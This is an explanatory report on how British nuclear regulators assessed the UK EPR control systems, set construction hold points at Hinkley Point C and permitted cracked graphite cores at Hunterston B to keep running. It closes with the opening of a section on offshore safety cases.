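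Operators also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls in the main control room or at the station for shutting down the reactor if they had to leave that room. They would normally use Class 3 screens and switch to better equipment if those screens failed. HSE thought they should have equipment of the right class from the start. It also asked the designers to prove that messages would cross the networks fast enough, because a delayed signal could start a pump too late.

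The British, French and Finnish regulators found similar problems with the original EPR design. In November 2009 they took the unusual step of issuing a joint statement, published by the French regulator, ASN, as the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They explained that if a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, the two should not fail together. The design did not meet this principle because its control and safety systems had so many complex connections.

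### Why two computers were not enough

The designers had also made very high claims for the computers' reliability. They estimated that the protection system would fail on 1 in 100,000 of the occasions when the reactor needed it, and the backup on 1 in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both on the same occasion would be

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion.

The multiplication is valid only if one failure does not make the other more likely. If a shared flaw disabled both computers on one occasion in a million, the chance of losing both would be about a thousand times higher than the estimate. Making either computer more reliable in other ways would hardly help. HSE had reason to worry about this because the same company had originally developed both platforms and the design linked them closely.

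HSE also doubted the separate figures. Nuclear standards and guidance normally limit the claim for a computer-based system to 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and the protection system's figure was ten times more ambitious than that. The backup's figure was at the limit for a Class 1 system, but the backup was a lower-class platform. As far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed it to the standards for nuclear protection systems.

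At Sizewell B, an existing British reactor, the operator claimed 1 failure in 10,000 for the main computerised protection system. For the most frequent faults, it claimed 1 in 10 million for that system together with a separate one that did not rely on software. EDF and Areva claimed that their two computers together would fail a hundred times less often than this combination.

Risk analysts had used these numbers elsewhere in the safety case to estimate how often the reactor might have a serious accident. The designers' own study showed that more believable figures would put the estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Levels, ONR's thresholds for unacceptable risk. An analyst who checked only the arithmetic could have found no error, because the weak figures came from another discipline.

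HSE suggested a backup that used simple hardware instead of software. It asked the designers to examine whether this was reasonably practicable, rather than ordering them to fit one. It would have been hard for them to argue that it wasn't, because the Olkiluoto EPR, Sizewell B and the competing AP1000 design all had such a backup.

### What the designers changed and how long it took

EDF and Areva agreed to add a backup safety system with no computers. They made network communication one-way, from the protection system to less important systems, and added Class 1 displays and manual controls. They also lowered their reliability claims for the computers. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* adds that they moved important control systems from Class 3 to Class 2.

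HSE considered these proposals sufficient to let the control systems proceed to Step 4, the detailed examination of evidence in the version of GDA then in use. The inspectors closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, 19 months after raising it, and treated the remaining work as a less serious observation. Areva executive Philippe Knoche called the Regulatory Issue the only main one relating to the EPR.

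Much of the detail was still missing. The six GDA Issues required, among other things, a justification of the new reliability figures, evidence that the backup differed from the computers, further independent testing of the protection system, and a plan for replacing an obsolete version of the Siemens platform. ONR issued the Design Acceptance Confirmation in December 2012, about three years and eight months after HSE's letter.

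Even then, ONR had not examined the detailed design and testing of the new backup, or the controls for the turbine and the fire detectors, which it had agreed to leave outside GDA. Where British documents did not yet exist, the inspectors looked at samples from Flamanville to see how the designers worked. ONR therefore accepted that the arrangement could be made safe, but a future licensee would still have to prove that the finished equipment was safe.

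In another discipline, fault studies, the designers found that one of the control systems needed an extra signal to shut down the reactor. According to ONR, the signal improved protection if the normal water supply to the steam generators failed at the same time as the main protection system. A control specialist can check that such a signal works, but finding out that the reactor needs it requires analysing the accident.

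The timing also mattered. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* pointed out that Areva would find changes harder in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced, than in Britain, where it had not started.

### The Rolls-Royce SMR and the two-year target

The main assessment now in progress is of the Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt small modular reactor that the company intends to build largely from factory-made parts. The assessment began in April 2022 and entered Step 3 in July 2024, according to ONR's *Active assessments*. ONR expected the three steps to take 57 months together and finish in December 2026. It had not announced a decision by early December.

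No regulator had examined the Rolls-Royce design before, so ONR could not draw on an earlier assessment from abroad. It hopes that such assessments will save time on other designs. ONR's *Civil nuclear roadmap to 2050* (2024) says they could cut the time needed for a Design Acceptance Confirmation by up to 50%, which would be two years of the indicative 48 months. This would require much closer work with foreign regulators, and a developer that had a mature design and understood British regulation.

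The official aim is now two years, following a government review of nuclear regulation. In May 2026, the regulators announced a new framework in ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). They plan to combine GDA with their existing process for early discussions with designers, and have adopted a policy on using foreign regulators' judgements. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reported that the government told them in September to begin assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy.

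Some recent assessments took about two years, but they stopped after Step 2. ONR's *GE Vernova Hitachi’s BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment* (2025) describes one that ran from January 2024 to December 2025. Another, of Holtec's SMR-300, ended in March 2026. The inspectors covered 21 topics and found no fundamental shortfalls, according to an Environment Agency press release. Neither design has been through the detailed examination of evidence that a Design Acceptance Confirmation requires.

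Inspectors can still find badly arranged control systems in a shorter assessment. Several of HSE's objections to the UK EPR began as observations in Step 2, when inspectors mainly examined the designers' claims. In a shorter assessment, they are less likely to learn whether test results support those claims, or whether two systems that should be independent use the same smart device.

Foreign assessments can fill some of this gap if they are recent, detailed and open to British inspectors. The international Convention on Nuclear Safety still requires ONR to reach its own decision, and ONR has to check that the foreign regulator examined the same design. The Finnish EPR had a hardware backup and Class 1 displays that the original British version lacked, so approval of the Finnish design would not have shown that the British one was safe.

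The target also leaves little time for redesign. HSE and the designers took 19 months to close one Regulatory Issue on the UK EPR, which would be most of a two-year assessment. Unless designers solve such problems before they apply, ONR will have to extend the timetable or leave more of the work until a company applies to build.

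## Hold points and consents at Hinkley Point C

ONR granted a site licence for two UK EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset in late 2012, around the time the design passed Generic Design Assessment. The licensee is NNB GenCo, a subsidiary of EDF. Construction began in 2016, and at chosen stages the company has had to stop until ONR gave permission to continue. All the permissions so far have been for stages before fuel is loaded.

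### Licence conditions 19, 20 and 21

Three of the 36 standard licence conditions govern a plant that is not yet operating. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces them:

- **Condition 19** covers construction and installation. The licensee must have adequate arrangements for controlling the work and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. If ONR specifies a stage, the licensee may not begin it without ONR's consent. ONR can also order the licensee to halt.
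- **Condition 20** covers changes to the design during construction. The licensee must classify each change by how much it matters to safety and justify it in writing. ONR can require its consent here too.
- **Condition 21** covers commissioning, in which engineers bring the finished equipment into working order and check that it behaves as designed. The licensee may not operate the plant until it has considered the test results, along with a safety case that takes account of changes made since construction began.

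### Primary and derived powers

The conditions leave most of the detail to the licensee's own arrangements, so ONR has two kinds of power over a project. Primary powers are written into the conditions. ONR can use one to set a hold point by issuing a specification, a formal notice that names a stage and requires the licensee to obtain consent before starting it. ONR releases the hold point by granting that consent in a second notice. A licensee that fails to comply commits an offence.

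Derived powers come from the licensee's own arrangements, which let ONR control certain stages. ONR usually releases these hold points with a formal letter called an agreement, though an e-mail or the minutes of a meeting may be enough for less important stages. According to ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), derived powers have no statutory basis, but ONR could use its primary powers if a licensee ignored a derived one. Both sides have a reason to prefer derived powers, because primary powers are often inflexible, while the licensee can update its own arrangements as the project changes.

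When ONR uses a formal notice or letter, the project inspector writes a project assessment report justifying the decision. A second inspector checks it and a manager accepts it. ONR publishes many of these reports for Hinkley Point C, so outsiders can follow its reasoning.

### Why ONR holds work before there is any fuel

Pouring concrete can make a safer design too expensive to adopt later, even though it releases no radiation. Suppose a tunnel will carry cooling pipes to a reactor, and inspectors think it should be wide enough for a larger pipe. The wider tunnel would have a safety benefit worth £1 million. Redrawing the plans before construction costs £100,000, a tenth of the benefit, so the licensee has to do it. Once the tunnel is finished, widening it costs £30 million. That is 30 times the benefit, well above even the disproportion factor of 10 that HSE lists for the higher public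 risks, so the licensee could reasonably refuse, although the risk is the same as it was before construction.

ONR wants to judge early enough to prevent what it calls "negative" or "reverse" risk arguments of this sort. It also tells inspectors to look out for minor preparatory work that would rule out a safer design, and for large projects that a licensee has split into several changes that each look unimportant alone.

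### The usual timetable and contentious decisions

ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for a permission, though the actual time depends on the size and quality of the submission. If ONR reads a draft early to save time, it should give no formal feedback until the licensee submits the approved version.

ONR has an enhanced decision process for exceptional cases. A manager might use it if a decision is likely to attract media coverage or a challenge from the licensee, or if it would raise risk temporarily to lower it permanently, as emptying a decaying waste store could.

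The manager sends the unsigned project assessment report to at least two senior or independent colleagues, who normally have five working days to say in writing whether they support the decision. They may not confer or see each other's answers until everyone has replied, a rule ONR adopted to avoid "group-think". If anyone disagrees, the manager has to resolve the difference and keep a record of how, and the division's director may convene a panel. The colleagues comment only on the decision and do not reassess the safety case.

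### The main permissions so far

| Date | What ONR allowed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | First nuclear safety concrete | Primary |
| July 2018 | Pumping station | Derived |
| November 2018 | Unit 1 nuclear island concrete | Primary |
| November 2021 | Bulk mechanical and electrical installation in unit 1 | Derived |
| June 2022 | Delivery of the first major reactor component | Derived |
| November 2022 | Unit 1 reactor vessel leaves the factory | Derived |
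| November 2024 | Installation of the unit 1 reactor vessel | Primary |
| By 2 June 2026 | Installation of the unit 2 reactor vessel | Derived |

ONR has also released hold points for lifting the unit 1 dome and starting low-voltage commissioning, according to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (2026), which ONR prepared for the energy department (DESNZ).

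### First nuclear safety concrete, 2017

The first hold point concerned the technical galleries, a network of mostly underground concrete structures that carry cooling water, gases and electricity around the site. ONR (2017) considered them relatively simple to build, but their position limits where other buildings can go, and their size limits what they can hold. Inspectors therefore asked whether the cooling pipes could take a higher flow if a later design needed it, and whether maintenance workers would have enough room.

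They also examined a proposed redesign of the ventilation for buildings that would house safety equipment. NNB GenCo was not about to construct these buildings, but a major change to them could have altered the layout of the site.

The specialist inspectors for civil engineering, external hazards and radioactive waste concluded that NNB GenCo's initial safety case did not support consent, but accepted the further justification it supplied. The company applied formally on 16 December 2016, and ONR gave its consent in March 2017, roughly in line with the three-month assumption. ONR and the company had rehearsed the process in 2014 because they expected a gap of more than three years between the licence and the first concrete.

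The work then went badly enough that ONR and NNB GenCo each investigated how the company had managed it. NNB GenCo had to write an improvement plan, and ONR raised three regulatory issues, a term it uses for both minor and serious shortfalls on a licensed site. ONR closed all three before it gave consent for the nuclear island. It had assessed the company's readiness in 17 areas of organisation before the first concrete, so even a broad assessment did not reliably predict how the company would perform.

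### The unit 1 nuclear island, 2018

The next consent was for a cross-shaped concrete slab of about 6,800 square metres, which supports the reactor building, the fuel building and the buildings that house the reactor's safety systems. The slab is typically 4 metres thick under the reactor building. ONR (2018) explained that it would fix the available space, some of the access routes and the way the buildings respond to an earthquake.

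Specialists in 16 technical areas assessed the design. The main pre-construction safety report did not sufficiently justify this step, so NNB GenCo wrote a supplementary one. ONR wanted 118 findings left over from Generic Design Assessment closed by this point. NNB GenCo had closed most of them and made adequate progress on the rest.

Meanwhile, NNB GenCo was seeking permission under condition 20 for three major design changes, because each affected the buildings on the slab. One changed access to the reactor cavity and the fuel transfer area, another was the ventilation redesign, and the third adapted the fuel building for dry storage of spent fuel. The evidence for all three was incomplete, but inspectors were satisfied that the company could finish it after the pour.

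ONR accepted a similar risk with the slab, since engineers would not confirm some of its design assumptions until after construction. It acknowledged that pouring the concrete might rule out a better option, but judged the risk small enough and recorded the uncertain points as regulatory issues. A hold point therefore makes someone at ONR decide, and explain in writing, how much uncertainty is acceptable before the concrete is poured, but it does not guarantee that every safer option stays open.

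The dates on the project assessment report also show that ONR did almost all of its assessment before NNB GenCo formally applied, so the time between application and consent can be a misleading guide to how long the assessment took. The inspector completed a first draft on 10 October 2018. NNB GenCo's board approved the release of the hold point on 2 November, the company applied that month, and ONR accepted the final report on 7 November.

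### Bulk installation, 2021

By the end of 2021 NNB GenCo was ready to fill the unit 1 buildings with pipes, cables and ventilation ducts. ONR's *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* reported that the installation would involve up to 4,000 workers and take three years. Four contractors had formed an alliance to do the work.

The main question for ONR was whether the new organisation could control so many people, many of them new to the nuclear industry. This phase had caused problems at Flamanville in France, though not at Taishan in China. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that ONR agreed to the work at the end of November 2021 despite several reservations. Parts of the company's organisation had yet to be "stress tested", and inspectors had found shortfalls in how it monitored health, safety and fire audits. They also doubted whether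 all the equipment arriving from manufacturers would be fit for purpose. ONR did not delay the start over the equipment, because workers would spend the first six months mostly on pipe supports, cable trays and ducting, which left time to improve the checks on manufacturers.

Later inspections support some of that concern. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025), an inspector noted cases in which a manufacturer had left out a design change and the installers found the omission only on site. The inspector thought this "not ideal" but was satisfied that the company's system had caught the errors. In June 2026 inspectors returned to examine how NNB GenCo tracks design changes, and ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) records a green rating under condition 20.

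### A hold point on the wrong component

In early 2018 ONR decided to control the delivery of the first major reactor component. NNB GenCo had found poor performance at Framatome, the French manufacturer, and everyone expected the first delivery to be the unit 1 reactor vessel from one of Framatome's factories. The schedule then changed, and the first component was a pump casing, a simple casting from an Italian factory that Framatome did not own.

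The hold point still applied because ONR had tied it to the next delivery, although its real concern was a particular factory. ONR assessed the casing and agreed to its delivery, but admitted that this would not fully meet the hold point's original purpose of checking how well NNB GenCo supervised Framatome's welding and assembly (ONR, 2022). It wrote a new plan for the later components, including the vessel.

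### The unit 1 reactor vessel, 2024

The reactor vessel, which holds the fuel, is a steel cylinder about 13 metres long that weighs almost 500 tonnes. NNB GenCo has to show that the vessel is so unlikely to burst that the design need not allow for it, because the safety case does not show that people would be safe if it did. This requires exceptionally good evidence about the steel, the welds and the inspections.

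Moving an empty vessel into a building mainly endangers nearby workers and equipment. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) states that ONR would probably not have required formal permission for those risks alone. ONR used a primary power because questions remained from the vessel's release from the factory in 2022. Some work to support the vessel's safety case was unfinished, there had been quality problems at Framatome, and Japan Steel Works had irregularities in its records for some nuclear forgings. ONR also wanted to publish its reasons for trusting such an important component.

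NNB GenCo had listed 20 open points when the vessel left the factory. The structural integrity specialists examined each one, along with calculations of how cracks might grow and the progress of independent tests prompted by the Japanese records. They found that 14 points were closed or adequately addressed and that the other six could wait. They also agreed to postpone 15 of 64 findings from Generic Design Assessment, because the work needed to answer them was scheduled for later.

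The inspectors' remaining concerns were about the "safe ends", short pieces of metal that the factory welds to the vessel's nozzles so that workers on site do not have to join two different metals. NNB GenCo still had to prove how strong the safe ends were under tension. The inspectors also found a shortfall, which they judged minor, in how the company had considered the combined risks to the safe ends. They did not require the company to resolve either matter before installation.

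The site inspector examined the building, the crane, the temporary lifting structure and the company's control of the work. Workers had struggled to fit the ring on which the vessel would sit, and had cut steel reinforcement to make room for it. ONR's inspectors spent months on this and concluded that the company had dealt with it adequately. Ten site inspections since April 2023 had ended in amber ratings. The site inspector considered that the problems behind these ratings either did not affect the vessel or were ones on which the company had made enough progress.

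The project inspector reviewed the contractors' plans for transporting and lifting the vessel, and a security specialist checked how the company would protect it.

ONR sent observers to NNB GenCo's own hold point panel and to its nuclear safety committee, which discussed the vessel for 90 minutes. They reported effective challenge at the panel and a diverse range of questions at the committee. When NNB GenCo applied for consent in October 2024, 12 actions remained open. The company had to close all of them before moving the vessel, with signatures from the panel's chair, the hold point manager and the head of its internal regulator. ONR planned to issue the consent about a week before the move, and asked for an update as each action closed.

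ONR gave its consent in November, and NNB GenCo installed the vessel in December. Some questions about the steel were still open then. ONR's inspectors had already decided which questions had to be answered before the lift and which could wait until commissioning.

### The unit 2 vessel, 2026

The second vessel arrived in January 2026, according to EDF's *Hinkley Point C takes another step forward as its second nuclear reactor* (2026). This time ONR used a derived power and based its decision on a single readiness inspection in May. Inspectors looked at the lifting arrangements, the condition of the vessel in storage and the readiness of the building, and found no shortfalls. Envirotec's *Colossal crane lifts second reactor into place at Hinkley Point C* (2026) reported on 2 June that the vessel was in position.

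ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* credits the confidence that inspectors had gained in the company's arrangements on unit 1. It describes the second process as much quicker without giving the length of either, but the dates allow a rough comparison:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal hold point to consent | 16 months (July 2023 to November 2024) | No primary-power hold point |
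| Final stage | One to two months, from application to consent | Five weeks at most, from inspection to vessel in place |

The 16 months include the time NNB GenCo needed to prepare its evidence, so they do not measure how long the company waited for ONR. The final stages differed much less. Most of the saving probably came from the inspectors' earlier work, since they had already written a full structural assessment and a separate report on the site for unit 1.

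ONR's guidance allows a decision based on inspection alone when the activity belongs to a series that ONR has already permitted, and the inspector can concentrate on what has changed. This makes sense for lifting plans and site procedures, which a company can reuse. It works less well for the vessels themselves, because each has its own forgings, welds and test records. A faulty record from a steelmaker could affect the second vessel even if the first was sound.

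Before the second vessel left the factory, ONR inspectors checked whether NNB GenCo had applied the lessons of the first, and ONR rated the result green. But the company did not need ONR's permission to ship it, although it had needed permission for unit 1's vessel. This lighter route also requires less explanation, because the decision record can refer to an inspection report, whereas the unit 1 consent came with a published account of the evidence for the vessel's strength.

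Past success can also make inspectors too confident. In November 2025 they made an unplanned visit to check that NNB GenCo had learnt from "previous events" during the installation of steam generators, which are also large and heavy. ONR rated the improved arrangements green. It intends to apply its experience from Hinkley Point C to Sizewell C, which will have two more reactors of the same design. This should save inspectors there a lot of repeated work, but a mistake they missed the first time could end up in all four reactors.

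### The remaining steps to fuel loading

Most of the remaining permissions fall under condition 21, as NNB GenCo moves from installing equipment to testing it. A main milestone is hot functional testing, in which engineers run the reactor's systems at high temperature and pressure without fuel. The company must finish work on the six open points about the unit 1 vessel before these tests begin.

The licence then gives ONR control over three further steps, if it chooses to use it:

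- **Bringing the first fuel onto the site.** Condition 4 allows ONR to require its consent.
- **Each new stage of commissioning, including loading the fuel.** ONR can specify these stages under condition 21. NNB GenCo's plan in 2018 was to write a new pre-commissioning safety report for the stages that involve radioactive material.
- **Operating the plant after commissioning.** ONR can demand the safety case and forbid operation until it consents.

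Once workers load the fuel, a mistake could expose people to radiation, and some repairs that are simple in an empty reactor will become difficult or dangerous.

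## Hunterston B and the cracked graphite cores

At Hinkley Point C, ONR could keep a reactor vessel out of its building until the company had answered enough questions about the steel. But Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, had been running since 1976, and the graphite bricks in its reactors, which nobody can replace, were cracking. ONR had to decide whether the station could keep running while EDF, its operator, was still finding out how the cracks spread.

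### What the graphite does and why it cracks

Hunterston B's two reactors, known as Reactors 3 and 4, were advanced gas-cooled reactors, a type unique to Britain. According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), each core had about 3,000 graphite bricks, 825 millimetres high and 460 across, inside a concrete vessel. Keys in slots called keyways held the columns of bricks in line. The graphite slowed neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, and its bulk slowed changes in temperature. Channels through the bricks held the fuel, carried the cooling gas and guided the control rods that shut the reactor down.

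Decades of radiation make the bricks shrink. Stress builds up at the keyways until, late in the reactor's life, a brick splits from top to bottom. A single crack less than 6 millimetres wide has very little effect. Wider cracks, and bricks in two or more pieces, loosen the structure and let the channels bend. The control rods run through channels in separate bricks. EDF had found no cracks in these bricks, but damaged bricks around them can still push the control rod channels out of line.

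If a channel bends too far, a rod may jam. Each reactor had 81 control rods. Twelve of them were especially flexible and could shut the reactor down by themselves, and a nitrogen system could then keep it shut down. ONR counted the flexible rods and the nitrogen system as extra protection, but EDF's safety case still had to show that every rod would go in, even during an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

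### The 2018 inspections

EDF can inspect the bricks only when the reactor is off. It examines a sample of the 308 fuel channels and uses a statistical model called CrackSim to estimate the damage in the rest. The safety case in force in 2018 set an "operational allowance" of 350 cracked bricks, the most that EDF could have in the core while it ran the reactor. It also gave a "damage tolerance level" of 700, the most that EDF had shown to be safe.

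Two ONR inspectors attended when EDF examined Reactor 3 in March 2018. EDF had told ONR beforehand how it would respond to different results, including that it would write a new safety case if more than 13 bricks in the sample were newly cracked. EDF found 25, according to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019). Eleven of these had cracked because a neighbouring cracked brick had opened up and split them. EDF's forecasts had left this effect out.

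With the effect included, EDF's central estimate for the whole core was 377 cracked bricks, and its estimate at 99.9% confidence was 505. Both were above the allowance of 350, which the reactor had probably exceeded before anyone knew. EDF consulted ONR and kept Reactor 3 shut down. That summer EDF inspected 38 more channels, chosen because they were close to known cracks, and found another 70 cracked bricks. Some bricks looked as if they might break into three or more pieces, which the safety case did not cover, and a few had shed fragments.

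Reactor 4 was about nine months younger than Reactor 3. When EDF inspected it in October 2018, the high estimate was 319 cracked bricks, which was within the allowance, but the number would soon exceed it. EDF asked ONR to let it run the reactor for four more months and to accept an operational allowance of 700 cracked bricks and a damage tolerance level of 1,331, about three-quarters of the bricks in the central part of the core.

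### Questions about Reactor 4

ONR's graphite inspector had almost no relevant good practice to use as a benchmark, since no other country has reactors like these. The inspector relied on the general principles and on outside advisers: statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory, specialists at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham, and an independent Graphite Technical Advisory Committee. Some of these advisers build their own models of the graphite, so ONR can compare EDF's results with independent calculations.

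EDF's forecasts assumed that an intact brick could not quickly break into three or more pieces. The committee accepted that the probability was very low, but not that it was zero. One brick that was intact in 2017 had two full-height cracks and three partial ones a year later. The statisticians added that EDF had seen so few badly broken bricks that even a 99.9% confidence level might not cover the uncertainty. A confidence level allows for chance within the model, but not for the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong. EDF reran its forecasts with more pessimistic assumptions, and the results stayed below the proposed allowance.

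EDF used a computer model of the whole core to work out how far the control rod channels would bend. It scored each channel on a scale where 0 means no distortion and 1 means that a rod would no longer fit. In one study, EDF placed about 525 cracked bricks around the core in the model, in 64 random arrangements. The worst channel scored between 0.1 and 0.3 in 63 of them and 0.4 in the other. The 0.4 was caused by four bricks with wide cracks around one control rod channel, and the score would have been the same even if every other brick had been sound.

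A score of 0.4 leaves a large margin. But the inspector concluded that the worst distortion depends more on where a few badly cracked bricks are than on how many there are in total, and that a margin expressed as a number of bricks was "potentially misleading".

EDF also built full-size control rod channels and bent them into different shapes to test the rods. The rods tolerated 20 to 30 millimetres of distortion in the simpler shapes and up to 15 in the most complicated. The model predicted no more than 10 millimetres in normal operation, about twice the worst distortion EDF had measured in the reactors.

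EDF's older calculations assumed that keys overloaded in an earthquake would keep holding the bricks together. ONR had told EDF to correct this if it wanted a higher allowance. When EDF allowed the keys to break in its calculations, some scores rose above 1, and the worst was 1.54. EDF then revised its model of the concrete vessel that passes the shaking from the ground to the core. In the revised model, much less of the movement from the same earthquake reached the graphite, and the score for a comparable level of cracking was 0.22.

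Because the safety case now depended on this revision, ONR asked a civil engineering inspector to assess it. The inspector accepted the new model but pointed out that EDF had used best estimates for the building's properties. With more cautious values, the worst distortion rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

Shaking tests on a simplified core partly supported the model. But the test rig contained no bricks in three or more pieces, and EDF had not checked the model against a test in which parts broke during the shaking. Inspecting the real core also cannot reveal the condition of the keys that connect its columns.

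A loose piece of graphite could block the grid where gas enters the fuel. In EDF's experiments, blocking 12.5% of the grid raised the fuel's metal cladding to 659°C, well below the limit of 870°C. But EDF calculated that the cladding would reach the limit at a 16.4% blockage and melt at 17.6%. Temperature monitoring would not reveal a blockage until it covered more than half of the grid, so the first warning would come after some cladding had melted.

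EDF put the chance of a serious blockage with fuel in place below 1 in 100,000 a year. The inspector thought this figure too uncertain to rely on and told the fault studies inspector to assume 1 in 10,000. This meant treating the blockage as a fault the reactor must be able to withstand.

EDF claimed that the core could tolerate 200 bricks with single cracks wider than 12 millimetres, but none of its calculations with the revised earthquake model included such bricks. EDF supplied the missing calculations after the inspector objected. ONR rates a case as the licensee first submitted it, so it rated this one amber. The inspector made four recommendations and did not object to the reactor running for four months.

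### Why ONR allowed only a few months at a time

ONR gave permission for Reactor 4 to operate in August 2019. Its announcement, *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019), said that the reactor's longer-term condition "remains uncertain" and that EDF would have to justify any further operation.

The limit was an amount of energy rather than a date, because the graphite ages with use. Engineers measure the energy a core has produced in terawatt-days, and a year at 80% power adds slightly less than 0.5. Reactor 4 could run until it reached 16.025 terawatt-days. Reactor 3 had stopped at about 16.185, and EDF had inspected about three times the usual number of channels there. ONR was therefore letting Reactor 4 approach a condition EDF had already seen in a very similar core. The comparison was not perfect, because Reactor 4 had some bricks that shrank unusually fast.

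ONR was less confident about anything beyond that point. EDF had forecast too little cracking in Reactor 3, when it had no older core to learn from. Monitoring during the run would not help much, because the best early sign of cracking is the force needed to move fuel through the channels, and EDF expected to refuel only once in the four months. A short run would end before many bricks were badly broken, and another inspection would then show whether the forecast had been right.

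EDF also argued that waiting for more test results would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and mentioned the commercial cost of lost generation. The inspector thought the strength of EDF's argument on reducing risk lay instead in the flexible rods and the nitrogen system.

### Reactor 3 returns

EDF submitted its case for Reactor 3 in June 2019, and ONR took 14 months to agree to it. No other reactor had more cracks, so ONR wanted stronger evidence, especially about debris. EDF reviewed every fragment it had seen and found that pieces came loose only after the cracks around them had opened widely. The cracks around most of the fragments in Reactor 3 would not open that far for at least a year.

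During this work, EDF found that it had underestimated the effect of an earthquake. The core would rock as well as slide, and the keys between the top of one brick and the bottom of the next could be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed. An earthquake would overload many more keys, and some might crack their bricks instead of just breaking.

After long discussions with ONR, EDF estimated that this could add as many as 100 bricks broken into two or more pieces. It already expected 49 by the end of a six-month run, making a total of up to about 150, and its calculations covered 300. ONR's graphite inspector accepted this but warned that the method was approaching the limit of what it could justify. For any later case, EDF would have to identify the main uncertainties and try to measure their combined effect.

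ONR (2020) announced the permission in August, 29 months after the reactor stopped. The permission allowed up to 16.425 terawatt-days, or about six months of operation.

### Did ONR move the limits to fit the cracks?

Campaigners have accused ONR of raising the limit whenever the cracks got close to it. A petition against the Heysham reactors, reposted in nuclear-news' *Shut down the radiation-damaged Heysham nuclear reactors now* (2026), makes this charge, and the figures from Hunterston B seem to support it:

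| | Case in force in 2018 | Reactor 4, August 2019 | Reactor 3, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational allowance | 350 | 700 | None |
| Damage tolerance level | 700 | 1,331 | 1,331 |
| EDF's high estimate of cracked bricks | 505 (Reactor 3 after inspection) | 467 (end of run) | 781 (end of run) |

EDF dropped the operational allowance from the 2020 safety case. Its forecast for Reactor 3 exceeded the previous year's allowance of 700. ONR openly describes EDF's strategy as justifying higher levels of damage as the core ages.

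ONR and EDF reply that the damage tolerance level was the amount of damage EDF had so far shown to be safe, not the point at which the core would fail, so better evidence could justify a higher figure. ONR's inspector thought the case for Reactor 3 was no weaker without the allowance, because it was limited to six months and the forecast was still far below 1,331. EDF said in 2019 that frequent inspections would let it keep demonstrating "large margins".

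Their reply is reasonable but limited. ONR did not simply approve what EDF sent, and some of the new evidence, such as the weaker keys, made EDF's task harder. The critics have a stronger point about the earthquake calculations. EDF got unacceptable results, revised a model and then got acceptable ones. A second specialist checked the revision, but no real earthquake of that size has tested it. The number of cracked bricks is weak evidence for either side, because four badly placed ones can matter more than hundreds of others.

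### Closure and the reactors still running

In August 2020 EDF announced that it would begin decommissioning Hunterston B by January 2022, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The station had been due to close in 2023. Later in 2020 ONR gave Reactor 4 a second limited permission, to run up to 16.25 terawatt-days. In April 2021 it allowed each reactor a final run of about six months. The three permissions for Reactor 4 added up to well over a year of operation, with an inspection between runs. The station closed in January 2022, and EDF expected to hand it over in 2026 to Nuclear Restoration Services, which will continue the decommissioning.

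EDF still runs gas-cooled reactors at Torness in Scotland and at Heysham and Hartlepool in England. Torness and Heysham 2 have a later design, which EDF considers more tolerant of earthquakes. EDF found the first three cracked bricks at Torness in February 2022. That June, ONR accepted a safety case for running Torness and Heysham 2 after cracking had begun (*Agreement to NP/SC 7810*, 2022). ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) covered a new case for operating with more damage and beyond 16.5 terawatt-days.

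The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, obtained ONR's graphite assessment from June 2024. The inspector found shortfalls in EDF's forecasts that raised a question about EDF's ability to predict the state of the core. ONR still let Torness keep operating because it judged the risk tolerable. In November 2024, ONR advised EDF that ageing problems should give it "pause for thought" before extending the lives of these stations. The Ferret reported that EDF postponed Torness's closure from 2028 to 2030 less than a week after that advice.

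The estimated number of cracked bricks in the first Torness reactor then rose from 585 in March 2025 to 782 in August. EDF says the core would be safe, and would shut down in a major earthquake, even if every brick in its central part were cracked. If so, an error in the forecast matters less than it did at Hunterston B. ONR nevertheless opened a formal regulatory issue about the forecasts. After an inspection that September, its expert panel saw a "trend of under-predicting cracking", according to The Ferret's *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running by cutting nuclear safety*. ONR and EDF still disagreed after a series of meetings in 2025 about how much damage the case should allow. ONR opened another issue about EDF's measurements of crack widths and fragments, and closed it after EDF corrected several errors.

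Pete Roche, of the anti-nuclear group SCRAM, fears that EDF and the government will bully ONR into accepting smaller margins. ONR replies that the present cracking is within the safety case and that it will not let a plant run unless it is satisfied the plant is safe. Outsiders have less information now than they did about Hunterston B. ONR published its specialists' detailed reports on that plant, but it blacked out most of the 35-page assessment from June 2024, citing national security.

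Inspectors have also been checking how EDF's staff look for damage. In November 2025 they examined the quality of EDF's graphite inspections at Heysham 1 to prepare for a later decision on permission (ONR, *Heysham 1*, 2026). The next month they checked whether staff at Torness could use the load on the fuel-handling machine to detect loose graphite before the fuel reached a narrow part of the channel (ONR, *Torness*, 2026).

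Torness is still due to stop generating in 2030. The leader of East Lothian Council has suggested that it could run until 2032 or even 2034, according to nuclear-news' *Torness could keep generating power for years beyond 2030* (2026). EDF would first have to convince ONR that it can predict the state of the graphite that far ahead.

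## Offshore safety cases in Britain after Piper Alpha

Britain adopted its offshore safety case system after Piper Alpha, the worst accident in the history of offshore oil. HSE normally allows 180 days to assess the safety case for a production platform that may operate for decades, whereas ONR took 14 months to decide whether Reactor 3 at Hunterston B could run for another six months.

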